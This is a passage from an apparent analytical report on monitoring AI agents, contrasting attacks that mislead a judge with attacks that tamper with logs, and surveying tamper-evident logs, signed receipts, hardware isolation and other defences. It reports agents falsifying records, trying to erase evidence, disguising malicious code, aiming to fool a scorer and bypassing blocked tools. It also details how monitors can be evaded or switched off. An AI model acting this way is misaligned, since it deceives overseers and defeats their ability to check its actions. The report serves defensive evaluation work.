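The 96 transcripts are about 7% of the total and probably an undercount, since the automated search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways. METR argues that agents would probably not have jumped straight from crude tests to tampering that left no trace, so the investigators should have seen something in between. This argument is reasonable but weaker for the message board, because the investigators' copy dates from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the software holding the board. For those last days, the argument depends mainly on the agents having had little reason to change old messages.

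Most of the transcripts also had small gaps, partly because the agents' environments sometimes reset and wiped their recent activity. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them and estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase evidence. None seems to have succeeded, but a deliberate gap would have looked much like an accidental one.

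The agents showed little interest in changing their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. This helped the investigators a great deal, since the agents often wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to fool the scorer. An agent that expects someone to read its reasoning may reveal less about its intentions.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), so the investigators relied on AI agents to read and summarise them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One summary didn't make clear that the agent it described had disguised a malicious code change with a bland description. METR found no deliberate deception by the summarising agents but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any. Someone who reads only a summary depends on the agent that wrote it, even if the stored transcript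 is untouched.

### Keeping the record out of reach

The simplest defence is to record and store the agent's behaviour somewhere the agent can't write. In the OpenAI incident, agents that edited their local logs achieved nothing, but the agents could still falsify new entries because they could reach part of the system that ran their commands. Both the recording point and the store therefore have to be out of the agent's reach.

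OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists confined execution and enhanced monitoring among its planned improvements. It also argues that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true of the attack, since the transcripts recorded most of it. Confinement is probably more useful against falsified commands, because a guardrail can only assess the command it receives, even if that command is false.

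The next step is append-only storage, where the recorder can add entries but not change or delete them. Some storage systems enforce this for every user. An agent that steals the recorder's password can't rewrite old entries, though it can add false ones. The company still has to trust the store's administrator and rely on nobody stealing the administrator's password.

### A hash chain with three entries

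A hash chain makes changes visible even when the storage fails to prevent them. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody can in practice find two texts with the same fingerprint. A toy version is easier to follow. Give each entry a code number for its content, and calculate:

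fingerprint = last two digits of (3 × previous fingerprint + 7 × code)

| Entry | Content | Code | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 12 | 0 | 84 |
| 2 | Copy records to an outside server | 45 | 84 | 67 |
| 3 | Write the closing note | 30 | 67 | 11 |

If the agent changes entry 2 to "copy records to the backup server", with code 20, the entry's fingerprint becomes 92. Entry 3 still contains 67, so anyone who checks the chain finds the break. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then follow an entry with fingerprint 84. Swapping entries 2 and 3 breaks it for the same reason.

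The last entry has no such protection, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, a plain chain revealed every edit except the one in the final entry.

A more careful attacker would change entry 2 and then recalculate entry 3, which gives a final fingerprint of 86. The log is consistent again, and only someone who had noted the original 11 could detect the change. A chain is therefore a weak defence unless its latest fingerprint is also kept somewhere the attacker can't reach.

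The Agent Flight Recorder does this by publishing fingerprints. It groups events into batches, typically of 100, and combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. Anyone can check that an event belongs to a batch of 100 with only seven other fingerprints. The recorder then links each batch to the one before:

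published value = hash of (this batch's root, previous published value)

It puts this 32-byte value on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation can rewrite. In the tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and divergent version, without false alarms. Without the published value, it detected none of the divergent versions, because each was internally consistent. A log that an attacker has fully recalculated is in effect a divergent version, so the perfect score depends on publishing the value.

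Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. These costs are trivial next to the time an agent spends on almost any command. Publication is a trade-off between money and the time for which new entries remain unprotected. At one event per second, for 100,000 events:

| Events per batch | Longest unprotected period | Cost on a low-cost blockchain | Cost on the main Ethereum blockchain |
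|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The dollar amounts depend on assumed fees, and the workload was mostly synthetic, with only 38 events from real coding agents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the recorder. It misses any action that bypasses it and any messages that agents exchange through other channels. Nobody can tell from the log alone that an event is missing within a batch. If the company loses the stored contents, the fingerprints prove only that a log existed. A dishonest operator can delay publication, which also stops when the blockchain is unavailable.

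The recorder also omits the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers may forbid logging it. This is a significant loss for a monitor because Taylor ranks that reasoning as the most informative signal at present. But a company with access to the reasoning could add it, since a hash chain can protect any text.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

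Another way to get a record that the agent can't alter is to have the services it calls write one, as Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents*. The agent presents an authorisation token with each call. The service checks the token, carries out or refuses the request, and writes a short receipt. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key and sends it to a public log. The owner later retrieves the receipts for that token and checks the signatures. An agent can't forge a receipt without the service's key.

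In the billing example, the company's customer database could issue a receipt when the agent read the records. The owner would find the receipt even if the agent had removed every trace of the read from its own log. The outside server that received the records would probably not issue one, since whoever runs it may well want the theft to stay hidden.

A service needs about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner needs about 0.28 milliseconds to check it. Each receipt is 467 bytes, and checking 100,000 receipts takes about 32 seconds of computing time. Figuera measured these times on a laptop and didn't include the time it takes to send receipts to a public log.

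A bigger obstacle than cost is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. An agent that does its damage without calling a participating service leaves no receipts, so to the owner it looks the same as an idle agent. A service can also collude with the agent's operator and sign false receipts. The public log can return ten receipts and withhold ten others, and the ten it returns would still pass every check.

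Services do keep records for their own security, however. These outside records are safer only if the agent can't reach them too. According to the news site The Record, Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 attack events during the July incident, which gave it evidence that didn't come from OpenAI. But these were ordinary logs without signed receipts, and the agents had broken into some of Hugging Face's servers.

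### Hardware that vouches for the recorder

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses hardware to separate the agent from its recorder. Each runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host computer. The agent can reach files and the network only through the recorder's machine, which checks each request against the user's rules, holds the real passwords and writes the log. An agent that takes complete control of its own machine still can't write to the log.

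An outsider also needs to know that the right software is doing the recording, which hardware attestation is meant to show. The platform fingerprints the software as it starts and signs the result. Airlock makes this signed fingerprint the first entry in its log, which ties the later entries to that software. The fingerprint doesn't prove that nobody has compromised the software since it started.

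Airlock then sends its records to an append-only ledger on another system. Each new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has stored a record of it. If the billing agent used such a connection, the ledger would contain the destination before the first customer record left the machine. File operations don't wait, so an attacker who took over the recorder could still erase the records of the last few seconds of file activity.

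Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average task took 85.7 seconds on the ordinary setup and 91.4 with Airlock, an increase of 7%. The ledger added another 4%, mainly because each task opened about 15 connections and each new connection waited 259 milliseconds. These averages are rough, since agents took different routes through the same task, and disk-heavy tasks even ran 4% faster with Airlock. No processor with the required hardware was on sale at the time, so the team emulated it on a small development board.

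The log also has gaps. It combines the reads and writes of each open file into one record to save space, and it doesn't trace the agent's internal computations or show why the agent did something the rules allowed. If the company's rules permit connections to the outside server, Airlock will let the theft through and log the connection accurately, but a judge will still have to recognise the theft.

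### New entries after a takeover

All of these logs share a limit described in Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 work on secure audit logs. Once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, cryptography can protect earlier entries but can't guarantee that new ones are accurate.

In the toy chain, an agent that controls the recorder can add a false fourth entry, "backup finished", with code 50. It can calculate the correct fingerprint, 83, as easily as the recorder could, and it can use the recorder's real signing key. The entry passes every check because a hash chain proves only that nobody has changed an entry since it was written.

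Suppose the recorder publishes a fingerprint at 14:00:00, and the agent takes over the recorder at 14:00:40. Any change to entries from before 14:00:00 will show. The agent can rewrite entries from the next 40 seconds unless a copy has already left the machine. Nothing recorded after 14:00:40 is reliable. Publishing fingerprints more often shortens the 40-second gap but doesn't protect entries recorded after the takeover.

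Airlock makes a takeover harder because the agent has to compromise a second, protected machine as well as the one it works on. If the agent succeeds, the limit applies to the second machine too, and Abdollahi and colleagues give no guarantee for records written afterwards. Receipts can still be reliable then, because other machines write them, but they cover only calls to services that issue them.

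Investigators therefore need to know when the takeover happened. In the OpenAI transcripts, METR could see the steps agents took to prepare their falsified commands, so it could often tell where a transcript became doubtful. A well-protected log should preserve such steps if they passed through the recorder. If they didn't, investigators may not know which entries came before the takeover and may have to doubt much more of the log than the agent changed.

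## Cases that are hard to place in either class

Some attacks are hard to classify as deception or input tampering because an AI monitor mostly reads text written by the agent it monitors. A mask worn in front of a camera is plainly a false face, but a misleading comment is a genuine part of the agent's output.

Biometrics has a mild version of the same problem. ISO/IEC counts behaviour as well as anatomy among the characteristics that identify people, and people can partly control their voice or signature. A mimic who speaks into a working microphone produces real speech, but this is still a presentation attack because the definition depends on where the attack happens and what it is for, not on whether the sound is artificial.

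### A rule based on the recording point

Location is also a workable way to classify attacks on AI monitors. If the recording point accurately records what reaches it and the judge receives what the pipeline normally delivers, the attack is a judgment attack, because any wrong verdict is the judge's own error. If the attacker interferes with the recording point or anything between it and the judge, the attack is a pipeline attack.

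The rule requires a known recording point, and some systems don't have a clear one. The evaluator doesn't need to know the model's intent to apply the rule.

### Misleading reasoning and instructions to the judge

The billing agent might copy out the customer records while claiming in its reasoning that it is making a backup. If the recorder saves both the claim and the command, this is clearly a judgment attack, and the remedy is the same as in version A.

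An agent can also report running a command that it never ran. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and notes that no operating system has to deal with operations that a program claims but doesn't perform. The judge can check the agent's report only if the recorder saves commands separately.

Text addressed to the judge is harder to classify. The agent's output might include an instruction to approve the run. The recorder saves the instruction exactly, so under the rule this is also a judgment attack. But if the judge obeys, the text has acted more like a command to a program than like evidence the judge weighed badly.

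Door terminals made by ZKTeco had a comparable flaw. The terminals could identify people by face or by QR code. Kaspersky, a security company, found that the software treated text in a QR code as part of a database command. According to GCVE's *CVE-2023-3938* (2024), a public record of the flaw, an attacker could log in as any user in the device's database. The camera worked properly and nobody replaced its image, so this wasn't an injection attack in the biometric sense, although programmers also call this kind of flaw "injection". A laboratory testing the terminals with masks would have had little reason to look for it.

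Calling such text a judgment attack is correct but too broad to guide a fix, because a judge that gets better at recognising theft may still follow the instruction. Evaluators should therefore report it separately from other judgment attacks, just as PAD laboratories report masks separately from photographs. Li and colleagues found that the model-based monitors in two coding products both read text that the agent controls, and that one also reads the agent's justification for its action. This leaves the monitors exposed, but the researchers didn't try to get a harmful action approved, so they didn't show how often an attack would work.

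One defence is to limit what a misled judge can permit. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, describe a monitor that settles most actions by fixed rules and refers only the rest to a language model, which they assume an attacker may mislead. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant instructions for the agent to find:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
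|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Rules and a language model | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Rules only, refusing everything they don't settle | About the same as with the language model | 42.7% |

The language model therefore made the agent far more useful without measurably reducing security. But these attackers were outsiders, and an untrusted model that writes to its own judge may do better.

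### Summaries by the watched model

The same instruction can fall into a different class if a language model summarises the log for the judge. Suppose the summariser follows the agent's instruction and leaves out the copying command. The judge then gets an incomplete record, so this is a pipeline attack, even though nobody has edited a file. Running the protected log through a clean copy of the pipeline might not reveal the attack, because the clean summariser could follow the same instruction. The evaluator has to compare the summary with the full log.

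If the watched model writes the summary itself, the class depends on which other records exist:

| Independent full log? | What the judge reads | How to classify a false summary |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The summary and the log | Judgment attack: the summary is one more claim to check |
| Yes | Only the summary | Pipeline attack: the model is working as part of the pipeline |
| No | Only the summary | A false claim about acts that nothing recorded |

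Using a copy of the watched model as the summariser is no safer. The copy may have no access to the agent's machine, but if developers can't rule out that the original would act against them, they can't rule it out for the copy either. METR's investigators had this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise an attack that the same model had taken part in.

Some products don't provide an independent log. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With permission checks switched off, the first two could rewrite their own transcripts. The attempt failed in Gemini CLI, but only because a filter happened to block the type of command used. When a session resumed, each of the three products loaded a forged transcript entry as a genuine message from the user in all eight runs. These tests show what the software allows but don't measure how often a model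 would try it. A company that uses such a transcript as its record has no recording point in the strict sense, since the agent can change the transcript.

A summary can also replace the record when there is no attack. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents commonly condense their working memory when it is full, and that errors or planted text may remain in the condensed version. A monitor that reads only this memory sees only what the agent kept.

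### A changed world or a changed instrument

An attacker can leave the monitor alone and change the thing it measures. One example in the vault dataset by Roger and colleagues combines this with actual tampering with the measurements. A robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, so the hardness check gives the same result. Other code replaces the checks for shine and printed contents with ones that always give the expected answer.

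Roger and colleagues count all of this as measurement tampering. Under the recording-point rule, using the rock is a judgment attack, because a working instrument correctly measured what was there, while replacing the two checks is a pipeline attack. The two kinds of attack need different repairs. Weighing the object might expose the rock, while protecting the code would have prevented the other two checks from being replaced. The rock is the closest AI counterpart to a mask that an attacker shows to a sensor that is, in ISO/IEC's words, "operating properly".

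It isn't always easy to tell the instrument from the world it measures. The billing agent's job is to fix a failing test. If it replaces the program that runs the tests with one that always reports a pass, it has clearly tampered with an instrument. If it weakens the test instead, the program correctly reports that the weakened test passed. The test file could count as part of the code the agent is working on or as part of the instrument that checks that code.

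Suppose agents weaken the test in 30 runs and replace the test program in 10. An evaluator who treats the test file as code will report 30 judgment attacks and 10 pipeline attacks, while one who treats it as equipment will report 40 pipeline attacks. Both choices are defensible, but readers can compare the two results only if they know which choice each evaluator made.

### A judge trained on poisoned data

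Suppose an attacker adds examples to the judge's training data that label copying to a certain server as harmless. Months later, the judge reads an accurate log of a theft that used that server and approves the run. This is a judgment attack because the log is accurate, but classifying it that way doesn't help the developer much. Tests on thousands of saved runs may miss the problem if none of them involves that server.

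The training data is also a record, with its own storage and route to the judge. Applying the rule to that record classifies the case as a pipeline attack. This suggests a better repair, which is finding the false examples, retraining the judge and restricting who can change the data. The evaluator therefore has to say which record the classification refers to.

Biometric enrolment offers a close parallel. An applicant can submit a morph, a picture that blends two faces, so that the stored reference matches both people. Either person can then pass the check without wearing a mask, injecting video or interfering with the camera. ISO/IEC exclude morphing from their series on presentation attacks, although they say that its detection is measured in similar ways. Their draft on injection does cover enrolment, and Carta lists morphs among the images that attackers inject. The draft therefore covers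 an injected morph, but neither standard covers one that the applicant submits on paper. Both also exclude direct changes to the database or to a stored reference, which are closer to editing the judge itself.

### Switching the monitor off

If an agent switches off part of its monitor, the classification depends on which part. Stopping the recorder is a pipeline attack, because the judge receives less than it otherwise would. Stopping the judge fits neither class, because the record stays accurate but goes unread. Changing the verdict afterwards also fits neither class. That last attack is a realistic concern, because Li and colleagues found that Codex CLI's reviewer stores its verdict in a file that the agent can write to.

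In practice, whether a case counts as deception or tampering matters less than what happens when the monitor stops responding. Li and colleagues gave the two model-based monitors five kinds of failed reply, including an empty one, a dropped connection and no answer for 100 seconds. Both monitors blocked the action every time, after retrying for one to three minutes. An agent that disabled its judge in one of these ways would only have stopped its own work. A monitor that reads logs after the event can't block anything, so the company needs a separate alarm for logs that stop arriving.

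The two biometric standards leave out attacks that override the comparator or the decision, and ISO/IEC's presentation series also excludes removing the sensor. Excluding sensor removal matters little at a bank, because someone who unplugs the camera still needs a match to get into the account. An agent usually carries on until someone stops it, so it is more like the banned gambler at the casino, who benefits when the camera is off. ISO/IEC would call the gambler a concealer, meaning a person who wants to avoid recognition.

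### Acts that nothing records

Suppose the company logs every command the billing agent runs, but not the network connections that other programs open. A program the agent wrote sends out the customer records while the tests are running. The log correctly shows that the agent ran the tests, nobody alters it, and the judge is right to find nothing wrong in it.

Activity on a channel that the company doesn't record is a third kind of failure, separate from judgment attacks and pipeline attacks. The judge hasn't misread anything, so it isn't a judgment attack. It resembles a pipeline attack because the judge can't distinguish an entry that was never written from one that was deleted. However, a protected copy or a hash chain can reveal a deletion, while a log that never contained the entry would pass both checks. The company has to record the channel or close it, and neither a better judge nor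 a safer log would do that.

Computer security has had a term for the missing property for more than fifty years. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on the US Air Force's problem with computers shared by people with different security clearances, some of whom might write hostile programs. The study recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user is allowed to do. It has to meet three requirements:

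- It is tamper-proof.
- It is always invoked, so that no access goes unchecked.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Pipeline attacks exploit a monitor that isn't tamper-proof, and unrecorded activity exploits one that isn't always invoked. Judgment attacks correspond less closely to the requirement that a monitor be small enough to check. People can check Anderson's monitor because it only looks up permissions in a list, but nobody can check a language model's judgment that thoroughly. Many AI monitors aren't reference monitors, because they only read logs and don't control access, but they still miss whatever bypasses them.

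Anderson's example of a failure is the Honeywell 635 computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for tasks such as input and output the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that check suspended. GCOS III could not itself count as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson's rule is that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements. If the billing company doesn't record what its test program does, it has to trust that program as much as it trusts the recorder.

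Current agents have similar gaps. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell, which runs typed commands, had no such check. The model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. A monitor that covered only the file tool would have recorded the blocked attempts but missed the writes. Pirch and colleagues rated system logging as absent in three of the four open-source agents they studied and partial in the fourth.

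Kairos reduces the problem by monitoring the boundary of the virtual machine in which the agent runs, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts appear as the same kinds of file and network operations. Checking each operation adds about two milliseconds. But Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent has no other way out of the virtual machine, and they exclude covert channels, which carry information by means not intended for communication.

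Other recent designs depend on the same assumption, that the agent has no other way to act. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) relies on isolation to ensure this. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) treats it as an assumption about how operators deploy the system. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) likewise leaves it to the system's setup and doesn't try to prove it.

An evaluator can partly test the assumption by performing known acts through each route and counting how many appear in the log. If all of 300 independent test acts through the shell appear, the recorder probably misses fewer than 1% of such acts, but that result doesn't apply to any other route. Anderson had a similar objection to "tiger teams", which tested systems by attacking them, because a system's security is still unknown if a team finds nothing. Blocking every unrecorded route gives stronger assurance. In a demonstration in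 *Stop Means Stop*, a tool runs on an isolated network, where any connection that bypasses the monitor fails.

The biometric standards don't help classify this case, because all nine of their attack points lie inside the biometric system, and an intruder who walks in through an unlocked side door never encounters that system. Poisoned training data and a disabled monitor are easier to compare, since they resemble some of the nine points.

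### What an evaluator must write down

The distinction holds up well when the recorder is independent and the judge reads its log directly. Elsewhere, the class often depends on the design of the monitor:

| Case | Class | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reasoning | Judgment | Clear if the recorder is independent |
| Instructions to the judge | Judgment | Becomes pipeline if they mislead a summariser first |
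| Summary by the watched model | Judgment, pipeline or neither | Whether a full log exists and the judge reads it |
| Changed world | Usually judgment | What counts as an instrument |
| Poisoned training data | Judgment for the run, pipeline for the training data | Which record the evaluator means |
| Monitor switched off | Pipeline or neither | Which component stops |
| Unrecorded act | Neither | Clear once the evaluator knows that no recorder covered it |

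An evaluator can settle most of the doubtful cases by writing down the following before the test:

- the recording point for each type of evidence, and who can change it
- every component between the recording point and the judge, including any model that writes summaries
- the tests and other instruments that count as part of the monitor
- the source of the judge's training data, and who could have altered it
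- what the system does when a record or a verdict fails to arrive
- every known route by which the agent can act, marked as recorded, blocked or neither

Doing this in advance matters because an evaluator who has seen the results could move failures into whichever class looks better. The list of routes is the hardest part to complete. For the billing agent, the list might mark shell commands as recorded, direct web access as blocked, and connections opened by the test program as neither. The evaluator can't estimate a miss rate for those connections from the monitor's logs, however many runs they cover.

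## The argument for modelling the two separately

The case for giving judgment attacks and pipeline attacks their own tests and their own results rests on five premises:

1. The defences against the two classes differ.
2. The evidence differs as well. A judge's errors are rates, while a hole in the pipeline works again once an attacker has found it.
3. A monitor's result against one class does not predict its result against the other.
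4. A pooled score makes the weaker class hard to see.
5. A capable attacker picks the weaker class.

If results on one class of attack did predict results on the other, an evaluator could run only the easier test. If attackers didn't choose between the two, an average over both classes would describe the risk fairly well.

### Different defences

Version A of the billing example calls for a better judge and version B for a log that the agent can't alter, but some measures help in both. If the company's network equipment keeps its own record of outgoing transfers, the judge has more evidence in version A and can spot the contradiction with the altered log in version B. Narrower permissions that stop the agent from connecting to unknown servers would prevent the theft in both versions. A company with little money might reasonably start with these shared measures, but most of the remaining defences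 work against only one of the two classes.

### MITRE's split of Defense Evasion

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, faced a similar choice in network security. Its public catalogue of attackers' methods, ATT&CK, groups them by the aims they serve, called tactics. Until April 2026, a single tactic called Defense Evasion covered both fooling a security tool and breaking it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release of 28 April split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

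MITRE describes Stealth as concealment "without modifying security controls or compromising collection and monitoring feeds". It describes Defense Impairment as breaking the tools and feeds "so defenders can't see or trust what's happening".

| | Stealth | Defense Impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of techniques | 30 | 18 |
| Examples | Giving malicious files ordinary names, disguising code, using stolen accounts, impersonating a trusted person | Disabling security tools, clearing system logs, preventing the logging of commands, changing firewall rules |
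| State of the defender's tools | Working | Disabled, altered or unreliable |

MITRE split Defense Evasion partly for consistency. It defines a tactic as the attacker's goal in using a technique. According to *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, a post by the security software company D3 Security, Cat Self of MITRE explained that Defense Evasion didn't fit this definition because it runs through the whole attack.

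A later post, D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), describes how analysts handle the two differently. They look for Stealth by searching recorded activity for patterns that don't fit. For Defense Impairment, they look for expected signals that didn't arrive, then contain the problem and check that the affected tool is still sound. D3 adds that most security teams haven't invested in noticing missing signals, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells a product that does this.

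MITRE's guidance shows the same difference in method. *Detection of Defense Impairment* (2026) lists warning signs that include stopped services, gaps in incoming data and monitoring programs that stop reporting. *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) recommends strict permissions, controls on configuration changes and regular checks that every machine's monitoring program is still reporting. A company can do most of this without deciding whether any recorded action was malicious.

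The precedent supports having two classes, but MITRE does not divide them at the recording point. MITRE lists clearing a user's command history under Stealth, but preventing the system from writing that history under Defense Impairment. If a monitor relied on the history, both would be pipeline attacks. MITRE also puts rootkits under Stealth, although they hide other programs by changing what the operating system reports. One Stealth technique includes suppressing logs, which the tactic's definition seems to rule out. According to D3, some techniques now belong to both tactics, but MITRE's two lists have none in common.

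ATT&CK is also a catalogue rather than a test, so while its split is evidence that network defenders find the distinction useful, it doesn't show that testing the two separately finds more weaknesses.

Some practitioners made the distinction before MITRE did. SpecterOps' *Evadere Classifications* (2021) suggests asking, when someone claims that an attack bypasses a sensor, whether it bypassed the sensor's logging, the product's default detections or the customer's own detections. It recommends starting with data collection, because everything later depends on it.

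### Rates and repeatable holes

A judge's results are given as rates because it catches some attacks and misses others. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, had a language model review saved runs of office tasks, one action at a time. It flagged 66 of 81 unsafe runs (81.5%) and 8 of 68 safe ones (11.8%). The rates depend on the threshold for flagging a run, which here was one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious". Without the rule about suspicious verdicts, the judge would have caught 61.7% of the unsafe runs and flagged 7.4% of the safe ones.

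A pipeline flaw that allows tampering tends to give more consistent results than an attempt to deceive the monitor. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, the three coding products accepted a forged transcript entry every time, so repeating the same attempt further would have added little. For the same reason, laboratories report a pass or fail for tests with injected data, not an attack error rate.

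The difference is only one of degree, though, because judges can have repeatable weaknesses too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the judge refused to review a run because the task involved taking screenshots "silently". Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help, but removing that word did. The researchers treated refusals as alarms, so the run was still flagged. But if one word can change a judge's behaviour, an attacker may be able to find a phrase that misleads it every time.

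Pipeline defences can also have error rates. A company that checks whether its monitoring programs have gone silent has to decide how long a silence to accept. With a limit of one minute, ordinary restarts may set off alarms, but a limit of one hour gives an attacker an hour to work unseen. Some tampering also depends on timing, such as rewriting entries before the recorder publishes their fingerprint, and may work only occasionally.

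An evaluator can measure how reliably attacks work by repeating every successful one, whether it deceived the monitor or tampered with its inputs. If an attack succeeds in 20 out of 20 independent attempts, its true success rate is at least 86% at 95% confidence. The developer should treat that as a vulnerability even if the flaw is in the monitor's judgement.

### Whether one result predicts the other

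This premise has the least evidence of the five. It is plausible because the judge's skill and the log's permissions belong to different parts of the monitor, and replacing the judge doesn't change who can write to the log. A direct test would be to attack 20 or 30 monitors in both ways and compare the rankings. No such study of AI monitors seems to be public. The injection attacks by Carta and colleagues on good PAD systems offer only weak support, because the study didn't compare products.

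There are reasons to expect some connection between the two. A company that is careful with its judge is probably careful with its logs too. A more capable model should also be better at both misleading the judge and gaining access to the logs.

The argument holds even if the two results are related. Suppose their correlation were 0.8, which would be high. Measuring one would still leave the other with √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its original spread, so an evaluator who had tested only the judge would have removed only 40% of the uncertainty about the log.

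### What a pooled score leaves out

All the figures in this example are made up for illustration. A judge misses 5% of attacks when the record is intact. When the agent tampers with the record, the change goes unnoticed 20% of the time, and the altered record then gets past the judge 98% of the time. Tampering therefore succeeds in 0.20 × 0.98 = 19.6% of attempts. An evaluator makes 90 judgment attacks and 10 pipeline attacks and works out the overall share that should succeed:

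pooled score = 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 19.6% = 6.46%

A score of about 6.5% is close to the judge's 5%, even though tampering is almost four times as likely to succeed as deceiving the judge. The score also depends on the mix of attacks the evaluator chose. With 50 attacks of each class, the same monitor would score 12.3%. Evaluators have a practical reason to include more judgment attacks, since they can run those on saved logs, but including more of them lowers the score whenever the pipeline is weaker than the judge.

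A pooled score can also lead a developer to choose the wrong repair. Suppose the developer can afford either a judge that misses only 1% of attacks on intact records or checks that miss only 5% of tampering:

| | Judgment attacks that succeed | Pipeline attacks that succeed | Pooled score | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5% | 19.6% | 6.5% | 19.6% |
| Better judge | 1% | 19.6% | 2.9% | 19.6% |
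| Better tamper checks | 5% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5% |

Better tamper checks cut the success rate of the attacker's best option to about a quarter of what it was, whereas a better judge leaves the success rate of tampering at 19.6%. The pooled score still favours the better judge.

A better judge could make tampering slightly more likely to succeed. If the altered record looks like ordinary work, the judge flags it only by mistake, which in this example happens 2% of the time. Halving the judge's false alarms would raise the success rate of tampering from 19.6% to 19.8%. A judge that could recognise forged entries would lower that rate, but a test on intact records doesn't measure this ability.

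The evaluator has to make enough attempts in each class to estimate both success rates reliably. Splitting the results of the same 100 attacks into two scores would not achieve this, because only ten of them target the pipeline. At tampering's 19.6% success rate, there is an 11% chance that all ten would fail. If two succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

### An attacker who can choose

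An average is the right figure for failures that nobody causes on purpose. Disk failures and tired reviewers' mistakes aren't aimed at the weakest part of a monitor, so a company that knows how often each occurs can add up the expected losses.

In the example, the pooled success rate of 6.5% is right only for an attacker who tampers in one attempt out of ten. An attacker who chooses between deception and tampering by tossing a coin succeeds 12.3% of the time, and one who knows the monitor well succeeds 19.6% of the time.

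It is less clear how well current models would choose. The agents in the OpenAI incident apparently chose to falsify the records they thought a scorer would read, but no such scorer was in use. The evidence on human attackers is somewhat better. Carta thinks they turned to injection partly because defences against presentation attacks had become good.

An agent's permissions also limit its choice between deception and tampering. An agent that can't reach the log can't tamper with it, however weak the tamper checks are. The evaluator should therefore give the test attacker the same permissions as the deployed agent.

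Even 19.6% can underestimate how often a well-informed attacker succeeds. Suppose the company keeps five logs and forgot to set up tamper checks on one of them. If the evaluator spreads the attempts evenly over the five logs, 20% of the changes go unnoticed, as in the example. But an attacker who knows which log has no checks succeeds 98% of the time and can repeat the attack. A report on pipeline attacks should therefore describe each vulnerability as well as give the overall success rate.

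### Assuming an intact record

The most common-sense objection is that testing the pipeline is someone else's job. Security teams have tested permissions and storage for decades. A researcher measuring how good a judge is should hold everything else constant, including the record. On this view, a miss rate for the judge and an ordinary security test of the log server already cover the whole monitor.

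Zhang and colleagues explicitly take this approach by putting tampering outside the scope of their work. They assume that attackers can't delete or change recorded events or falsify their origin. Their logs are append-only and stored where the agents can't reach them.

Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, make a similar assumption about a different kind of monitor. They study what happens if an attacker takes over part of a service that registers AI agents and decides which ones may contact each other. Their monitor compares the requests that reach the service with the changes in its database. It needs a complete record of the requests and an accurate view of the database, and their security analysis assumes that both logs arrive through channels that would reveal tampering. But they suggest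 reading the network traffic directly if the service's own logs aren't reliable.

Three other papers from 2026 also cover only part of the problem:

| Paper | What the researchers examined | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | How well a judge reads agents' records | Tampering with the records |
| Laws and colleagues | Whether requests match changes in a database | Tampering with both logs on their way to the monitor |
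| Hempel and colleagues | Fixed rules backed up by a language model | Other ways out of the agent's virtual machine |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Whether changes to a log can be detected | Whether a judge would understand the log |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | A recorder that the agent can't reach | Whether a judge would recognise harm that the rules allow |

Five papers are too few to show how common each assumption is. But none of the five appears to report both a judge's miss rate and a tampering success rate for the same monitor.

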